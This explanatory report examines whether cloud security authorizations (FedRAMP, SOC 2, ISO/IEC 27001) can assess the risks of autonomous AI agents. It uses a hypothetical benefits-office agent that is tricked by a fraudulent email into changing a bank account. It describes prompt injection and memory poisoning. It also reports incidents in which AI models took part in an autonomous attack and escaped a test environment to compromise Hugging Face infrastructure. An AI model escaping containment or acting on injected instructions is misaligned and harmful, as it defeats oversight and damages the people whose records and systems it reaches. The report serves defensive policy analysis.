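# Whether security authorization frameworks built for cloud software can evaluate autonomous AI agents

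## Security authorizations and AI agents

A security authorization is a formal decision, based on a security assessment, that an organisation may use a computer system. Governments and large companies usually want one before they put sensitive information into software that somebody else runs. US federal agencies use the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) for cloud services. Private buyers more often base their decision on a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate.

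These schemes were developed for ordinary software but now also cover products that run on AI models. By early November 2026, FedRAMP had given full or pilot certifications to Perplexity, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government, according to Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*. Companies increasingly sell such models as AI agents, systems in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools to reach a goal. It is unclear how much of an agent's risk an authorization for cloud software can detect.

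A benefits office in a US federal agency, for example, might receive 2,000 emails a day from claimants. The office wants an agent to read each email, look up the claimant's case record, update the record where necessary and reply. Somebody has to authorize the system before the office can switch the agent on.

### The steps of an authorization

Assessors consider three properties of the information in a system, which NIST (2024), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines using federal law. Confidentiality means keeping to the restrictions on who may see information, and it is lost if the benefits office emails one claimant's medical details to another. Integrity means guarding against improper changes or destruction, and it is lost if a case record has the wrong bank account number. Availability means that people can reach and use the information reliably when they need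 it, and it is lost if caseworkers cannot open any records for a week.

Federal agencies protect these properties through the Risk Management Framework, which has seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor (NIST, 2016).

Preparation includes defining the assessment scope, the set of components and data flows that the assessment will cover. The choice of scope matters a great deal because assessors spend their effort on what is inside it. FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) requires cloud providers to include every resource that is likely to handle federal customers' data or to affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability.

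The agency then rates the sensitivity of the information by how much harm the loss of each property would do. Limited harm counts as low impact, serious harm as moderate, and severe or catastrophic harm as high. The whole system takes the highest of these ratings. In one of NIST's worked examples, payment information rates low for confidentiality and availability but moderate for integrity, so the system that holds it rates moderate. The benefits office's system would probably rate moderate or higher, because a wrong entry in a case record can stop somebody's income.

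The rating determines which controls the agency starts with. Controls are individual safeguards or requirements, such as encrypting stored data or reviewing logs. NIST catalogues them in Special Publication 800-53 and publishes a standard selection, or baseline, for each impact level. The agency adds and removes controls to suit its circumstances, then puts the resulting set in place and documents how it did so.

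The assessor then gathers evidence that the controls exist and work. FedRAMP divides this job into verification, which checks whether the provider implemented what it documented, and validation, which checks whether the implementation produces the intended result. For example, if a provider has written that its staff review access logs every day, an assessor verifies the statement by finding the logs and review records, and validates it by checking whether the reviews catch the kind of access they are meant to catch. The evidence can be configuration data, event records, test results, a sample of cases or a conversation with the engineers. FedRAMP warns that documentation alone cannot prove that a measure exists or works.

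The authorizing official, a senior manager, receives the assessor's findings and a plan for fixing the problems found. The official then decides whether the agency can accept the remaining risk. An authorized system may therefore have known weaknesses, provided the official has seen and accepted them. After authorization, the agency continues to monitor the controls and the system's environment for changes that would undermine the decision.

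### FedRAMP, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001

If every agency went through all this for every cloud service, hundreds of assessors would examine the same product. The White House Office of Management and Budget created FedRAMP in 2011 to avoid that, and Congress wrote the programme into law in 2022. FedRAMP arranges one assessment of a service for agencies to reuse. By law, they must presume that the assessment is adequate for their purposes. Young (2024), writing as the budget office's director, set out the limits of that presumption in *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*. FedRAMP's approval "is not an endorsement of a product or service", and an agency can overcome the presumption by showing a need for more.

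In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm assesses a company's service against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and reports its opinion, much as it would when auditing accounts. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for information security management systems, which are the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to find and treat its security risks. A certification auditor looks first at whether that system works and examines individual safeguards as evidence.

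| | FedRAMP | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Usually an independent assessor that FedRAMP recognises, then FedRAMP itself | A licensed accounting firm | A certification body, normally an accredited one |
| Against what | SP 800-53 controls or Key Security Indicators, plus FedRAMP's own rules | The Trust Services Criteria: security always, and availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy if the company chooses | The standard's requirements for a management system, with a reference list of 93 controls from which the company justifies its selection |
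| For how long | Usually a new independent assessment every year, with quarterly reports in between | Type I covers a single date; Type II covers a past period, often six to twelve months | Three years, with surveillance audits in between |
| Resulting document | A package describing the service, its safeguards and the assessors' findings | A confidential report with the auditor's opinion, the tests and their results | A short certificate that names the scope |

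A buyer with only the ISO certificate knows that an auditor found a working management system within the stated scope, but knows little about any particular safeguard. A SOC 2 Type II report is much more detailed, but it covers a period that has already ended. Under FedRAMP's certification rules (FedRAMP, 2026), a provider can use a Type II report from the past 12 months to enter at the lowest of four levels. ISO/IEC 27001 is not on the list of accepted frameworks. FedRAMP accepts no outside framework for the higher levels and has ruled out reciprocity.

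### FedRAMP's rules of June 2026

In late June 2026, FedRAMP released the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which rewrite its requirements and replace scattered guidance documents with one rulebook that FedRAMP intends to keep stable through the end of 2028, MeriTalk (2026) reported. The rules have applied to new certifications under FedRAMP's newer process since July 4, 2026. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) lists January 1, 2027 as the date they become binding for everyone.

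That newer process is FedRAMP 20x, and the older one is Rev5, named after the fifth revision of SP 800-53. According to FedRAMP (2026), Rev5 relies mainly on documented plans and 20x mainly on measured outcomes. A Rev5 provider explains how it meets each control in the baseline, while a 20x provider has to show that it achieves the security outcomes listed in short statements called Key Security Indicators, increasingly through repeated automated checks. FedRAMP will stop taking applications for new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027, but existing ones will stay active until at least the end of 2028.

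Under both processes the provider picks one of four certification classes. The evidence in the last column is what 20x asks for.

| Class | Closest earlier level | What FedRAMP presumes it adequate for | Evidence under 20x |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready | Pilots, testing and uses with very low or negligible risk | A recent outside assessment, such as SOC 2 Type II, and answers on seven Key Security Indicators |
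| B | Low | Most low-impact systems, and some others with extra safeguards | A fresh independent assessment; FedRAMP recommends one automated check per indicator |
| C | Moderate | Most low- and moderate-impact systems, and some high-impact ones with extra safeguards | A fresh independent assessment, two automated checks per indicator and six months of metrics |
| D | High | Most systems at any impact level | A fresh independent assessment, four automated checks per indicator and 18 months of metrics |

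FedRAMP says its classes measure how much assurance a provider has agreed to supply, meaning how detailed its information is and how often the provider updates it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) instead describes the classes as the "level of security" that a service provides, a reading FedRAMP explicitly rejects. It says many providers with excellent security choose Class A or B because the higher classes cost more to maintain. A Class C agent product therefore comes with more evidence than a Class B one, but is not necessarily safer.

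Few services had completed the full 20x process by Will's report on November 3, 2026. Perplexity held the first Class C certification under the new rules, and seven services held Class A. ChatGPT (Class C) and Gemini for Government (Class B) had certifications from the pilot phase. Nearly 100 more products were moving toward certification, including some of Anthropic's.

### Who accepts the risk

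FedRAMP called its approval an "authorization" until 2026. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that the program dropped the word because too many people, inside and outside government, took it to mean that the whole federal government had accepted a product's risk, which had never been the case. FedRAMP Certification is a reusable finding about a cloud service. Each agency still decides for itself whether to grant an authorization to operate to the system in which it uses that service. Will's report that Perplexity's certification "allows" two departments to use the product omits this second decision.

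Under FedRAMP, the agency's official takes responsibility for the information the agency processes, the configuration it selects, the integrations it switches on and the controls it operates itself. FedRAMP tells agencies to authorize their own system, with the cloud service as one component, and never to write a standalone authorization for the service.

The benefits office would follow the order of work in FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization*. The office first describes who will use the agent, which records it will touch, which other systems it will connect to and which uses the office forbids. It then rates the system and chooses controls. Only after these steps, it compares certified products, reading each provider's package to see which features the certification covers. It configures its chosen product, tests its own setup and sends the results to the authorizing official. The signed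 authorization should state the approved use, the information involved, the required configuration, any restrictions and the conditions for continuing. If the office chose a Class A product, FedRAMP (2026) would advise against authorizing it for more than 12 months unless the provider was working towards a higher class.

The office carries the risk of its own use, but the same rules limit the evidence it can demand. An agency must not require a certified provider to hand over material beyond what FedRAMP requires, unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a "demonstrable need" and notifies FedRAMP. An agency may always ask for clarification. The restriction makes sense for a reuse programme, since providers would otherwise face a different questionnaire from every agency. But if FedRAMP's package leaves out something the office wants to know about the model, the office has to make a formal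 case for getting it.

### The parts of an agent

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, uses four tests drawn from earlier work rather than trying to settle on one. A product counts if it can do most of a task without continuous user input, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things in its environment with tools it chooses, and handle loosely worded instructions across related tasks. The benefits agent is narrower than the products in the index, which excludes internal and single-domain systems. But 13 of the 30 products are business platforms where customers can build agents, and an office like this one might well start from such a platform.

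The centre of the agent is the model, which takes in text and produces text but cannot by itself open a case record or send anything. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents in their index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so the company that sells the office its agent may be renting the model from another company. Where such a third-party resource could affect federal data, FedRAMP's scope rules require the provider to document how and why it uses the resource and what it has done to limit the possible harm.

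The office or the provider writes the instructions, which describe the model's job in ordinary prose, such as "answer questions about claims, update contact details on request, and pass appeals to a caseworker." Tools are programs that run at the model's request. The benefits agent has three, for looking up a case, updating a case and sending an email. Memory is whatever the agent carries forward, either within a task (the text so far) or between tasks (such as stored notes about a claimant).

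Permissions are what the agent's account can technically read, change or send. The case system enforces them, much as it does for a human caseworker. The benefits agent's account can read and write case records and send replies from the office's address. It needs access to every claimant's record because the office can't predict who will write in each day.

### One email through the loop

A conventional program connects these parts by running the model repeatedly. Suppose a claimant writes that she moved on the first of the month and asks whether she will keep her housing supplement.

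The program combines the office's instructions, a description of the three tools, and the email into the model's first input. The model outputs a request to look up the case by her claim number. This request, known as a tool call, is only text until the program acts on it. The program forwards it to the case system, which checks the account's permissions and returns the record. The program adds the record to everything the model has received so far and runs the model again. The model then outputs a second tool call, to put the new address in the record. The case system makes the change and confirms it. On the third run, the model outputs a reply to the claimant and a call to send it. On the fourth, it outputs a note that the task is complete, and the program moves on to the next email.

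The model's output determines which tool runs at each step of that sequence and with what content. The program fixes only the cycle of running the model, carrying out the tool call and feeding back the result. Another email would lead to other steps, and the same email might do so on another day. The model also receives the claimant's words in the same stream of text as the office's instructions. This makes prompt injection possible, in which a model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction.

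At 2,000 emails a day and three tool calls per email, the office's agent makes about 6,000 tool calls a day. A caseworker who spent five minutes checking each email and its reply would need 167 hours to check one day's emails, which is a full day's work for about 21 people. The office could have staff approve only certain actions, such as changes to bank details. Staufer and colleagues use a scale of autonomy that names the user's possible roles, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. With this many emails, the office's staff will be observers for most of what the agent does.

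### Authorization and permission

Security writing uses "authorized" in two senses, and confusing them matters with agents. NIST's guide describes systems as "authorized for operation" when an official has approved them. It also defines confidentiality through "authorized restrictions" on access to information, where the word concerns who may see what. "The agent is authorized to read case records" could therefore mean that an official has approved the system, or only that somebody has given its account read access. "Permission" is the clearer word for access.

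The two can come apart in practice. An administrator can create the agent's account, with full access to the case records, before any official has looked at the system. After the official has signed, an administrator can widen the account's permissions in a few minutes, and the signed document will go on describing the narrower ones until somebody notices. ("Agent" is ambiguous too. The agents that FedRAMP's scope rules place outside the programme are programs that a provider ships for installation on an agency's own systems, an older use of the word that has nothing to do with AI.)

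The provider and the benefits office divide responsibility for the agent's parts. The provider's certification covers the service that runs the model, stores the memory and carries the tool calls, as far as these are within the certified scope. FedRAMP leaves configuration and integrations to the agency, so the office's own authorization has to cover the instructions its staff write, the connection to the case system and the permissions of the agent's account. How the agent handles a particular email depends on the parts each is responsible for and on what the claimant wrote.

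## The claim that authorization misses agent risk

Suppose the benefits office buys a certified product, configures it as the provider recommends and gets its authorization signed. An email then arrives in a claimant's name, asking the office to pay her benefit into a new bank account. Her former partner, who knows her claim number, wrote it. The agent looks up the case, changes the account number and sends a confirmation. It has permission to do all of this, the connection is encrypted and the logs are complete. Whether an agent acts on such an email depends on its model, and critics of the authorization schemes object that nobody assessed how the model behaves.

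Written out in full, the objection runs as follows:

1. A security assessment supports conclusions only about the properties that its criteria examine.
2. The criteria of schemes such as FedRAMP, SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 examine configuration, access and procedure.
3. Much of an agent's risk depends on what its model does with the inputs it meets.
4. Nobody can infer that behaviour from configuration, access and procedure.

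Therefore, an authorization that rests on these schemes does not evaluate much of the agent's risk.

The argument includes the premise about inference because assessors can learn about things they have not examined directly. For example, a surveyor who measures a beam also learns something about the load it can bear.

The premise that an assessment supports conclusions only about what the assessors examined is hard to dispute. It is less obvious that the criteria cover only configuration, access and procedure. Assessors who follow FedRAMP's guidance already examine the running service and question its engineers. They could learn a good deal about a model that way if the criteria called for it, so the second premise depends on how the criteria are worded.

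The share of the risk that depends on the model varies by agent. If the benefits agent only drafted replies for caseworkers to send, its model could do much less damage. The model can also matter when the service around it is already familiar. In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available to agencies through ChatGPT Enterprise, which had FedRAMP approval. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of those models had taken part in an autonomous digital attack weeks earlier. The attack does not show that the government service was unsafe, but an official would want to know about it and could not learn of it from the service's configuration.

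The premise about inference is too strong, because configuration does show what an agent cannot do. If the benefits agent has no tool or permission for deleting records, an assessor can conclude that it will not delete any. Configuration also shows how much is at stake. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents on twelve dimensions, including the sensitivity of the data, the number of systems within reach and whether anyone can undo the agent's actions. A single high score puts an agent in the top risk tier. The benefits agent would be in that tier because it handles regulated personal data. An assessor could assign all twelve scores from a description of the agent and its setting, without running the model.

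None of this helps with the former partner's email, because the permission to change account numbers covers his request as well as an honest one. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a broader version of the problem, in which an agent causes harm by combining actions it was individually permitted to take. The premise therefore holds in a narrower form. An assessor can learn from configuration, access and procedure what the model is able to do, but not what it will do within those limits.

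### Three meanings of "cannot evaluate"

People who say that a framework cannot evaluate an agent may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

| Meaning | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors do not ask how the model behaves | Criteria and assessment reports that leave the matter out | A criterion that requires an answer |
| Assessors ask but have no method of finding out | A criterion on behaviour that a provider can meet with a policy document, or tests that fail to predict what agents do in use | A test whose results match how agents later behave in use |
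| Assessors could never find out through any list of controls | A proof or argument that covers every possible control, including controls that require testing | One working control that rests on a measurement of behaviour |

FedRAMP has come close to conceding that its assessors do not evaluate how well an AI service works. Its *Emerging Technology Prioritization Framework* (2024), a draft policy for moving generative AI services up the queue, said that authorization considers the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data but "does not certify the nature or quality of the functionality", which agencies have to evaluate themselves. According to IoT World Today, the final version kept that division of labour and used model cards, which describe a model's suitable uses and limitations. FedRAMP's later criteria for prioritizing AI services included single sign-on, role-based access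 and a guarantee that customers' data would stay separate. These documents governed queue priority and predate the 2026 rules, so they are only indirect evidence of what assessors look for today.

A similar division appears in GovRAMP's *Asking Your Providers About AI* (2026). GovRAMP runs a comparable scheme, mainly for state and local governments, and marks which listed products contain AI. But it advises buyers to ask the provider what the AI can do, whether a human must confirm consequential actions, and how much notice customers get before a model changes. This advice suggests that a GovRAMP listing doesn't fully answer those questions.

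Leaving functionality to the agency is a problem because an AI agent's functionality and security overlap. In an ordinary case-management program, a badly designed search page is a functional problem and a stolen password is a security problem. When the agent enters the former partner's account number, the same error is both a functional failure and a loss of integrity, one of the three properties FedRAMP sets out to consider.

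Assessors could send the agent several hundred test emails and count its mistakes, and FedRAMP already accepts test results as evidence. It is harder to know whether the count would predict the agent's behaviour in the office. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) argues that if an agent's compliance with rules shifts with institutional pressure, a benchmark score from a single date is not enough for deployments where compliance matters. Assessors also lack standard tests for some risks. In his survey of 116 papers, which ran to April 2026, Chu found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions, such as a false note planted in an agent's memory that alters its actions weeks later.

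The claim that no list of controls could reveal a model's behaviour is the easiest to refute, because one counterexample is enough. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) provides one for leaks of personal information, a risk that at least one certification standard for AI agents already addresses with a control. It uses published benchmark results in which testers put email addresses into a model's input and counted how often the model disclosed them. The rate was 0% with no further prompting, 51% after the testers added one example of a model giving away an address, and 84% after three examples. The taxonomy converts each rate into a severity score and grades the model on the worst score, which here gives an E, the lowest grade. This is better than averaging the rates, because the average of 45% would hide both the best result and the worst.

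The model in that example was GPT-4-0314, which is more than three years old, so the percentages can't be used to judge current products. The example still shows that an auditor can attach a behavioural measurement to a control and grade the result.

Chu's survey also contains a theorem that supports adding controls to a framework, but not the stronger claim. He divides an agent system into seven layers, including the model, its memory and its tools, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. If that is right, a framework with controls at only some layers will miss attacks confined to the others. Adding controls at the missing layers would address this gap.

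### Positions on the existing frameworks

Critics of existing frameworks often mean frameworks other than FedRAMP or SOC 2. Liu and colleagues write that general-purpose AI risk frameworks are not designed for the problems agents create. Their examples include the EU AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is separate from the Risk Management Framework that agencies use for authorizations. They add that US banking guidance on model risk explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* makes a similar complaint, that governance frameworks assume a human will review an AI system's outputs.

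Frameworks for cloud software are not necessarily worse in every respect. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber lists questions that it says older frameworks fail to address, including what an agent can access and what happens when it makes a mistake. But cloud security assessors routinely examine access, so the objection applies much better to the question about mistakes.

Others hold that an agent is software with an account, so the general controls for software and accounts apply to it. In *Auditing Agentic Behavior for FedRAMP Compliance* (2026), a video from Teleport, which sells access-management software, the security consultants George Chamales and Josh Rector conclude that organisations should manage agents with the frameworks built for human identity and access. NIST describes its Risk Management Framework as technology neutral and usable for any type of information system "without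 modification".

This view works well for the former partner's email, because many offices already require a second person to approve a change of bank details, whoever enters it. If one email in a hundred asks for such a change, the benefits office would have 20 approvals a day, which a single caseworker can manage. The view is less useful where the danger comes from the agent's own initiative. In July 2026, SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026) covered an incident in which AI models escaped a restricted test environment at OpenAI and compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, warned afterwards that companies unable to fix dangerous vulnerabilities quickly should not sell to agencies. Quick fixes protect the systems that an agent might break into, though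 in this case the models used flaws that nobody had known about. An agency also can't judge from a company's speed at fixing vulnerabilities whether its own agent would attempt a break-in.

A third group wants to keep the control catalogue and extend it. The *SAFEAI Full Report* from MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, proposes building AI-specific threats into the way organisations select and assess NIST's controls. NIST is writing control overlays for AI, so it belongs to this group as well as to the defenders of general controls. The two positions are compatible because an agency can follow the same seven steps for every system and still need different controls for an agent than for a payroll database.

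The disagreement is about how much risk remains once an agent has narrow permissions, complete logs and human approval for its riskiest actions. If little remains, general controls are nearly sufficient, and the premise that much of the risk depends on the model is false for that agent. If a lot remains, someone has to measure the model's behaviour, either as part of the authorization or alongside it.

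### The comparison with an office audit

Before the benefits office had an agent, caseworkers answered the same emails. A security auditor would have checked the locks, the staff's account permissions, the training records and whether anyone reviewed the logs. The auditor would not have judged whether a particular caseworker was likely to believe the former partner, and nobody would call the audit defective for leaving that out.

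The comparison is a fair challenge to the objection, because every assessment, even a good one, supports conclusions only about what the assessors examined. To show a defect, a critic must also show that the scheme is presented as covering the missing property, or that people need it to cover that property and have nothing else to rely on.

The office has other checks on its caseworkers. Managers interview them, supervise them through a probation period and review a sample of their decisions, and claimants can appeal. *Human Society-Inspired Approaches to Agentic AI Security* (2026) recommends some of these checks for agents, including approval for sensitive operations, separation of duties and review after the fact. But an office has to set them up deliberately for its agent. If the official accepts the certificate in place of an interview, probation and review, nobody has evaluated the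 agent's judgment.

Scale weakens the comparison further. A caseworker who spends five minutes on each email answers 96 in an eight-hour day, and a colleague may be harder to fool. The agent answers all 2,000 emails with the same model, so if a certain wording reliably fools it, anyone who learns that wording can use it on any claimant's record until the office notices.

Many organisations do test their staff's judgment, by sending them fake phishing emails and counting how many people click on the link. They do this because the security of the whole network can depend on one employee's reaction to one message. The benefits agent reads 2,000 messages a day from strangers and can change records in response, so the case for testing its reactions is at least as strong.

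### Misused certificates and faulty ones

A buyer can misread an accurate certificate by assuming it covers more than it does. If the authorizing official reads "FedRAMP Certified" as a finding that the model handles claimants' emails safely, the mistake is the official's. According to Schellman, a firm that performs these assessments, FedRAMP certifies that a standardized assessment was completed. But the mistake is easy to make with an AI product because the model is part of the product named on the certificate, whereas nobody thinks an office's security audit certifies its caseworkers.

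A certificate can also be wrong about the cloud security it is meant to cover. Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, reported that FedRAMP approved a large Microsoft cloud product although the company had not fully explained how it protected sensitive data moving between servers, and the government's reviewers could not vouch for its security. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, also pointed out that companies pay their own assessors, which creates a conflict of interest. These failings are serious, but they concern ordinary cloud security and would matter just as much if no product contained a model. They are not evidence that authorization misses agent risk, because even a fully independent assessor with complete documentation would learn little about the former partner's email from criteria that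 do not cover it.

Misuse and fault are hard to separate where the rules themselves encourage agencies to rely on the certificate. The law's presumption of adequacy covers only what the security assessment examined. But the "demonstrable need" rule also covers evidence about the model, and FedRAMP made it stricter while preparing the 2026 rules. The public preview of May 2026 applied the rule only to extra security requirements, and agencies requesting additional information only had to give notice. The June version (FedRAMP, 2026) extended the rule to requests for information.

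Under the rule, the benefits office can still write 500 emails of its own, some in the style of a former partner, and count how often the agent changes the account number.

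## What the authorization criteria examine

The benefits office would not need to write those 500 emails if an assessor had already run a similar test on the product. Assessors test what their criteria require, and FedRAMP publishes its criteria. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) groups 46 indicators under ten themes and lists related SP 800-53 controls for most of the indicators.

| Theme | Indicators | Main subjects |
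|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity education | 1 | Training for staff, developers and incident responders |
| Change management | 4 | Logging, testing and redeploying changes |
| Cloud native architecture | 8 | Defined functions and privileges, network traffic, attack surface, availability |
| Identity and access management | 6 | Accounts, authentication and permissions |
| Incident response | 3 | Procedures, after-action reports, patterns in past incidents |
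| Monitoring, logging and auditing | 5 | Which events to log, who reviews the logs, tests of configurations |
| Policy and inventory | 5 | Inventories, secure development, vulnerability disclosure, executive support |
| Recovery planning | 4 | Backups, recovery targets and recovery tests |
| Supply chain risk | 2 | Risks and vulnerabilities in other companies' products |
| Service configuration | 8 | Encryption, management of keys and passwords, removal of data |

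None of the 46 indicators mentions an AI model, a prompt or an AI agent. Most concern how the provider has configured the service, who can reach it and which procedures the staff follow, as the critics describe. A few also require tests of what a system does. For example, providers have to test whether they can recover from an incident and run automated tests on changes throughout deployment. The premise that the criteria cover only configuration, access and procedure is therefore slightly too narrow, but no indicator calls for a test of how a model responds to an email.

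FedRAMP's checks on the indicators are demanding. Its *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires assessors to examine a provider's safeguards at a technical level, reading the code where appropriate, and forbids them from reviewing only documents or screenshots. Providers in Class B and above must have every indicator independently assessed each year. If one indicator concerned the model's behaviour, the benefits office could expect technical evidence about it.

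### Indicators applied to the benefits agent

The indicators apply to the provider's service, but the office chooses its own controls from the same SP 800-53 catalogue, so similar questions come up for both.

FedRAMP asks providers to define strictly what their infrastructure and services can do, and with which privileges. An assessor of the benefits agent could confirm that the program carrying out the tool calls offers only three tools, none of which deletes records. The assessor would not learn which tool the model will call, or with what content, when a particular email arrives. A provider can define the model's job, such as "answer questions about claims", but cannot list in advance everything the model will write.

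Under the least-privilege indicator, each user or device can access only the resources it needs. This would keep the agent out of the payroll system and personnel files. But the agent needs every claimant's case record to do its job, so it could still send one claimant's medical details to another even if least privilege were applied perfectly.

A related indicator covers just-in-time permission, which a system grants when an account needs it and withdraws afterwards. The indicator also applies to accounts that programs use, including an agent's. For each email, the case system could open a single record for a few minutes, which would stop an email about one claimant from altering the records of others. The former partner would still succeed, because his email contains a valid claim number and the system would open the record he wants to change.

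Providers must also use secure authentication for these non-user accounts. The case system could then distinguish requests from the office's agent from those sent by another program posing as it. However, the agent presents the same credentials whether the claimant or her former partner prompted the request.

The logging indicator requires a list of the events that the provider will log, monitor and audit. If the list covered tool calls and the text that led to them, the office would have a record of all 6,000 daily calls and could trace a changed account number back to an email. But the provider draws up the list and might leave out the text. Even with complete logs, a fraudulent change can look like an honest one, so a reviewer might have to phone the claimant to tell them apart.

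Supply chain risk matters because the company selling the agent may rent the model from another company. Providers must continually identify and mitigate such risks and automatically monitor third-party software for vulnerabilities. Since November 2, 2026, product pages on the FedRAMP marketplace have also listed the third-party resources within the assessment scope and how the provider uses each one, so the office could find out whose model it is getting. Vulnerability monitoring works best for specific flaws that a supplier announces and fixes, but a supplier may never announce a model's general susceptibility to deceptive emails.

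### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001

The *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023), from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), sets out the SOC 2 criteria for evaluating a company's controls. *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*, from the audit firm Linford & Co, summarises four groups of criteria: access, system operations, change management and risk mitigation. A SOC 2 report on the benefits agent's platform would show the office who can reach the service, how the company approves changes to it and how staff detect processing errors.

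Alongside the criteria, the AICPA publishes "points of focus" that suggest what a company might consider in meeting them. Their 2022 revision encourages companies to look at access by system and service accounts, according to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022), so an auditor could well examine the agent's account. But the accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023) stresses that the points are only considerations and that the criteria themselves have not changed since 2017.

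Processing integrity concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately, which is closer to the model's behaviour than anything in FedRAMP's list. A wrong account number in a case record seems to be a clear failure of processing integrity. But a company can leave this category out of its SOC 2 examination, and an auditor who does examine it judges the system against the company's own objectives. AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) treats risks as threats to those objectives, which depend partly on the company's commitments to its customers. If the agent's seller has promised only that its platform carries out tool calls accurately, the change to the former partner's account met that commitment. If the seller has promised that the agent changes bank details only for verified claimants, the auditor can test whether it does. A buyer should read the commitments in the report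 before the auditor's opinion.

Annex A of ISO/IEC 27001 contains 93 reference controls. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 27001:2013 & ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Comparison* lists their four themes (organizational, people, physical and technical) and counts 11 controls that were new in 2022. ISMS.online's *Everything you need to know about the ISO 27001:2022 standard update* lists monitoring activities, secure coding and data leakage prevention among the new controls.

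Some of these controls would help the benefits office a good deal. For data leakage prevention, a filter could block outgoing replies that contain another claimant's details. For segregation of duties, a control that Dispel's *ISO/IEC 27001:2022 Controls* reproduces, an office could have a second person approve each change of bank details. Both safeguards limit the harm from a bad decision by the model, but neither shows how often the model makes one. ISMS.online's *Introduction to ISO 27001:2022 Annex A* explains that companies apply the controls to suit their own needs, so the office would have to ask whether the provider has either safeguard.

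Neither Annex A nor the revised points of focus has an entry on how language models behave. This is unsurprising, since both date from 2022 and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November that year. FedRAMP published its first indicators in May 2025. By the time it published the current version in June 2026, it had already certified several AI services.

### Whether general wording covers the model

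Control catalogues often leave technologies unnamed so that the same text applies to many kinds of system. Defenders of the criteria can therefore reply that a list doesn't have to mention models to cover them. One of FedRAMP's indicators requires providers to secure information from "unwanted access or modification", and the former partner's account number is certainly an unwanted modification. Another calls for continual review of the protection against denial-of-service attacks "and other unwanted activity", a phrase that could cover almost anything.

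SP 800-53 gives this reading more support. Its input validation control, SI-10, requires organisations to check the validity of inputs to the system. TAMU-CC's *SI-10 Information Input Validation* (2025), a Texas university's policy based on the control, says that screening inputs before they reach an interpreter "prevents the content from being unintentionally interpreted as commands". This nearly describes how to stop prompt injection, although the policy's examples are older attacks such as cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page.

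The penetration testing control, CA-8, is broader still. According to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, its purpose is to find vulnerabilities that adversaries could exploit, which would certainly include a model's tendency to follow instructions in strangers' emails. The information flow controls could extend to what the agent discloses in its replies, and the risk assessment controls to any threat the provider can identify.

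So an assessor who wanted to test the model could find a control to justify it, but that control may not require the test. A control requires testing only if a provider could not meet it in good faith without someone running the model.

A provider could meet the input validation control without validating the text of the emails its agent reads. Open Security Architecture's *SI-10 Information Input Validation* includes NIST's example of a field that accepts only numbers from 1 to 100, so the system rejects 387 and "abc". This works because someone has specified what a valid entry looks like. No such specification exists for an email from a claimant, and the former partner's message is a valid email. According to Cloudaware's *SI-10 Information Input Validation (M)(H)*, FedRAMP tells providers to validate all inputs and document any exceptions. The provider of the benefits agent could check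 the size and attachments of each message and list the free text as an exception.

FedRAMP's mapping suggests that the program interprets the control in this conventional way. The mapping links input validation to three of the 46 indicators, which concern keeping the attack surface small, limiting network traffic and developing software securely. It links none of the 46 to penetration testing, although FedRAMP also has separate rules on vulnerabilities.

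Penetration testing plays a larger part under Rev5, where assessors of Class C services must cover independent penetration tests and red team exercises every year. (A red team plays the part of an attacker.) NIST leaves the target of the tests to the organisation, but FedRAMP (2022) set a minimum in its guidance for testers, with six mandatory lines of attack:

- from outside against the provider's staff
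- from outside against the cloud service
- from a customer's account into the provider's management system
- from one customer's account into another's
- from a mobile app into the service
- from software installed on the customer's machines into the service

None of them involves sending text to a model to see what it does. Assessors may add attacks they consider appropriate, and a provider must be willing to consider their recommendations. If the two disagree, the authorizing official can decide that the extra testing should go ahead. A determined assessor might therefore get the model tested, but a test plan that leaves out the model still meets the guidance.

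The attack on the provider's staff is the most relevant to agents because it tests behaviour. FedRAMP requires the assessor to run or evaluate a phishing campaign against the provider's system administrators. The provider has to let the fake emails past its filters because the campaign tests the people and not the email security. According to the guidance, "Users are the last line of defense and should be tested". The assessor counts the clicks and the passwords entered, and treats any data submitted as a failure.

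FedRAMP therefore already requires assessors to measure how people react to an email. The benefits agent needs the same kind of test, but the requirement covers only people.

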